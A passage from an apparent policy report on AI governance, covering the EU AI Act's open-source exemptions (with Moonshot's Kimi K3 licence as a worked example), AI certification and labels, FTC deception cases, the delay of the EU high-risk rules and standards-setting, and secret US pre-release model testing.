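A recruitment firm that builds a hiring tool on an exempt model would get public information about the model's abilities and limits, but the developer wouldn't owe it the fuller documentation. The tool itself isn't exempt, however open its licence, because the Act treats hiring systems as high-risk. EuroProspects describes the open-source rules as tiers in which the exemptions narrow as the risk rises.

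### A worked example: Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. This comparison uses K3 and its licence, so it applies to K3.1 Pro only if Moonshot kept the same terms.

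The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page begins like a standard open-source licence and then adds two conditions:

- A company that sells access to AI models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

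Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

| | Open Source AI Definition | Commission's test | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use without asking | Required | Required, apart from proportionate safety limits | Not for large companies that sell model access |
| Weights | Required | Required | Released |
| Training code | Complete code required | Not required | Parts of the training infrastructure |
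| Training data | Detailed information required | Only the summary that every developer owes | Method of collection described, datasets withheld |
| Result | | | Fails both |

The separate agreement alone makes K3 fail the Open Source AI Definition because, as Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* explains, people must be free to use a system without asking permission. Moonshot couldn't get around this by calling only the weights open source, because the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* applies the same data and code requirements to "Open Source weights". K3 also fails the Commission's test, since the guidelines disqualify models that require separate commercial licences for specific uses.

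Moonshot released a good deal besides the weights. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's inventory of the release, lists six code repositories under standard open-source licences. But according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, outsiders still couldn't reproduce the model from scratch.

Moonshot AI's own wording is mostly accurate. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits the company with consistently writing "open weight" in its materials. But Beijing Municipal Government calls K3 open source in the headline of *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*, attribute the same phrase to a company post, though that may be their newspaper's translation. Buyers can therefore see a model described with the wrong term even when its developer has been careful.

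For K3, the licence probably makes no difference to Moonshot's duties under the AI Act, because the model's training has very likely passed 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the point at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of one). *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (genaiassembling) puts K3's active parameters at 104.2 billion, so about 16 trillion tokens would take it past the threshold. The much smaller Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025). With only that many, K3 would be 3% short before any later training.

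Pinsent Masons notes that a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. Unless Moonshot won that argument, it would have to meet every duty in the last column of the table of duties, even if it switched to a fully open-source licence.

The definition matters more for smaller models. Kimi K2 needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the threshold, and its licence added only the display condition. If a developer released a similar model today, three of the developer's duties would depend on whether it qualified as open. The Commission allows licences to require attribution but rejects restrictions triggered by the number of users, and K2's condition is an attribution requirement triggered by the number of users. I think the model would probably qualify, because displaying a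 name doesn't stop anyone from using it.

The K2-Horizon models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's K2, are an example of more complete openness. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists about 21.6 terabytes of training data, along with code and training logs, and the models carry a standard open-source licence. Under the Act, a developer that published the weights of a similar-sized model on the same terms but kept its data secret would get the same relief, so the exemption gives developers no reason to release their data.

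Enforcement is a separate problem. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the Act already covers developers outside the EU, but that people can keep copying a model's weights whether or not its developer has a European representative.

### Do labels and certificates win business?

Customers often choose an open model so they can move to a cheaper host. K3's licence limits this because, as Interconnected observes, almost every cloud platform that resells models already earns more than $20 million a year. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 through one marketplace when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's price. Matching prices are what one would expect if Moonshot's agreements limited competition, but they are weak evidence of it, because the hosts may have had similar costs or copied the only existing price in the first week. Either way, a buyer who took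 "open" to mean that any host could undercut Moonshot would have misunderstood the licence.

The best evidence on certificates concerns ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in all. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales grew faster. *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (Terlaak and King, 2006) found that certified US factories grew faster even though their operations hadn't improved enough to explain it. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble getting information about suppliers.

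AI buyers have the same trouble, so a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly bring in sales whether or not it improves anything. But this is inferred from evidence about factories. Roberts and Ziosi's interviews explain why companies want AI certificates, but the interviews did not measure what the certificates earn. The experiments on AI labels measured trust in imaginary products rather than actual purchases. A credible estimate of the certificate's commercial value would need several years of sales, contract or investment figures for certified companies and similar uncertified ones, and ISO/IEC 42001 dates only from December 2023.

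EU rules limit which labels a public buyer can require, while private companies can require any label, even a meaningless one. A public buyer may demand a particular label only if its requirements are verifiable, came from an open process, and were set by a party that the seller can't decisively influence. The buyer must also accept equivalent labels. These rules exclude a label that a developer wrote for itself, but they are less clear about one from an association of six large developers, where each has influence but none has control.

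### What a US enforcer has to prove

The FTC, the US agency behind the cigarette tests, can act against deceptive advertising without an AI-specific law. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, it must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

The easiest cases for regulators involve claims that someone can test. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had put it at 53% on general text. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. Both companies settled. Investors have some protection as well. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a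 combined $400,000 to settle the US securities regulator's charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

"Red-teamed" is harder to challenge. If a company used the word for a hiring tool that two employees had tested for an afternoon, the FTC would first have to establish what buyers take the word to mean, probably with a survey. The company could be liable even if only a significant minority of reasonable buyers mistakenly believed that outside specialists had done the testing.

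The company would reply that its test met the Frontier Model Forum's published definition. That isn't a complete defence, because customers' understanding of the term counts for more than the industry's. But if the customers are businesses, their understanding is judged as that of business buyers, and the company could argue that such buyers know how broadly developers use the term. A weak definition makes the case slower and less predictable, but not impossible. If the company had instead advertised "40 hours of testing by an outside firm", the FTC could have checked that claim against the invoice.

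"Aligned" is even harder to enforce, because a court might treat it as the seller's opinion of its own product. "Open source" is probably the easiest of these terms to enforce. In 2022 a US appeals court upheld an injunction that stopped the company PureThink from advertising database software as free and open source. PureThink had removed restrictions from another company's licence without permission. A rival brought the case, which shows that competitors can enforce a term's meaning themselves. But the case concerned software, where "open source" has had a settled meaning for decades. A developer sued over an AI model would call witnesses to say that the term's meaning is still disputed for AI.

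### Why the EU's high-risk rules are late

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council approved on 29 June 2026. For systems such as hiring tools, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites both new dates and argues that industry involvement in standard-setting could dilute the Act's limits on AI agents.

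The standards contributed because they were supposed to turn the Act's general duties into instructions. Without them, a company had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and then defend its guess to a regulator. Under the Commission's original proposal in November 2025, the duties would have started only after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other help were available, or on the dates now in the law, whichever came first. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which was an improvement because under the proposal each month of delay in the standards committees could have given companies another month without the duties.

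Lateness was one motive for the package, but politicians also presented it as a way to cut burdens and protect competitiveness, as Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. Besides the delay, the package exempted products under the machinery regulation from the direct application of the AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

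But the same package cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. The code of practice on marking was finished that June. Legislators seem to have been less willing to wait where companies already had instructions to follow.

### Obstruction or overload?

The only evidence of deliberate obstruction is motive and a few insiders' suspicions. A company that sells hiring tools gained sixteen months without the new duties, and the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the quality management standard by more than a year.

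The schedule is a simpler explanation for the delay. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, but the final Act appeared only in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline, so experts had to start writing standards for a law that was still changing. EN 18286 took 38 months from request to publication. Without a year of dispute, it would have come out around July 2025, still too late for the April deadline. The risk management standard wasn't the subject of that dispute, and it is even later. This suggests that most of the standards would have been late even if everyone had wanted them on time.

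Overload doesn't rule out obstruction. An overworked committee is easier to slow down, and a company can do it by raising reasonable objections one at a time. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need a record of who objected to which clause and whether they dropped the objection once the deadline had passed, but the committee's working papers are confidential.

Companies also had no need to sabotage a committee, since lobbying openly for a delay was easier and fairly successful. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked the EU for a two-year pause.

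Whether a delay does more harm than a weak standard depends on how long the weak one would last. Suppose that hiring tools wrongly reject 300 older applicants a year, and that a weak standard would prevent 100 of these rejections and a good one 150. If the good standard arrives sixteen months later, the total number of rejections it has prevented will match the weak standard's four years after the weak one would have started, and will then pull ahead by 50 a year. Waiting makes sense for a standard that will stay in force for a decade, but much less sense if the committee could publish the weak version now and fix it in two years.

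### Ways to stop a weak standard

| Check | Who can use it | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common specifications | European Commission | Replace a missing or poor standard with an official text | Officials need the expertise to write one |
| Formal objection | EU member states and the European Parliament | Ask the Commission to refuse, restrict or withdraw a standard's legal effect | Comes after the drafting, and the Commission decides |
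| Certification mark | The body that owns the mark | Stop companies from using the label without meeting its rules | Others can create an easier label |
| Civil society funding | Governments and foundations | Pay for people to attend throughout the drafting | Gives them no vote |

On paper, common specifications are the strongest check. They give companies the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A credible threat to write one would also change the bargaining over standards, since companies could no longer assume that the alternative to a weak standard was no standard. But as of February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any for AI, so the threat hasn't been very credible. Companies can also lobby the officials who write them, as they did with the codes of practice.

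A formal objection is better suited to a single bad clause. The Commission can cite a standard with a restriction, so that following that clause gives no legal protection but following the rest of the text still does. Campaigners can't file an objection themselves and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one.

A certification mark would help most with words like "red-teamed", which no law defines. EU and US trademark law already bar the owner of such a mark from selling the kind of product it certifies. This rule is less protective than it sounds, because the owner can be an association whose members all sell the product. The EU has gone further with environmental and social labels. Since September 2026, companies may not show consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority created it or it is based on a certification scheme with independent checks. A similar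 rule for AI labels would remove those with neither, though it wouldn't guarantee that the remaining schemes were strict.

Funding is slower but takes effect earliest, while people are still choosing the wording. If a full-time expert costs €120,000 a year, ten would cost €1.2 million. That is more than a quarter of what the Commission now pays its four stakeholder organisations for work on all European standards, but still small for a public budget. I would start with funding because the other checks depend on someone outside industry understanding a draft well enough to find the weak clause.

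### The October 2026 proposal

In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation that would strengthen some of these checks. According to Adach, its main elements include common specifications, new rules on transparency and inclusiveness, and a way to designate additional standards organisations. The transparency rules address the complaint behind the Ombudsman's inquiry, but their value will depend on whether they cover experts' employers and early drafts or only finished texts.

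In a statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business groups welcomed the proposal's faster legal recognition for technical specifications. However, they wanted common specifications and the newly designated organisations to remain a last resort, since heavier use could split the system into competing texts. They also worried that the proposed free access to standards might use up money that now helps small companies send experts.

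Their most important objection is that the proposal, as they read it, limits stakeholder groups to working on standards that the EU has requested in support of its laws. If the limit stays, unions and consumer groups could have a funded seat in JTC 21 but not in SC 42, where much of JTC 21's wording originates.

Designating more standards organisations might bring in a body that works faster or includes more outsiders, but it could also encourage the forum shopping that Lerner and Tirole modelled. That risk is smaller if the Commission decides which body gets each request.

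### Secret terms in the United States

In the United States, by contrast, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

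Government testers may be tougher than any standards committee, and forcing a leading developer to withdraw its best models is a severe measure. They also move much faster than JTC 21. But a buyer who hears that a model "passed government testing" can't find out which tests it passed. The public can't compare drafts, see how many companies took part or judge whether the test fits its purpose, so if developers negotiated an easier test in private, nobody outside would know.

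There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train models to pass published questions, and a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might itself be dangerous to publish. But the government could publish the list of risks, the rule for passing and the names of the organisations that helped to write the test without revealing any of the questions.
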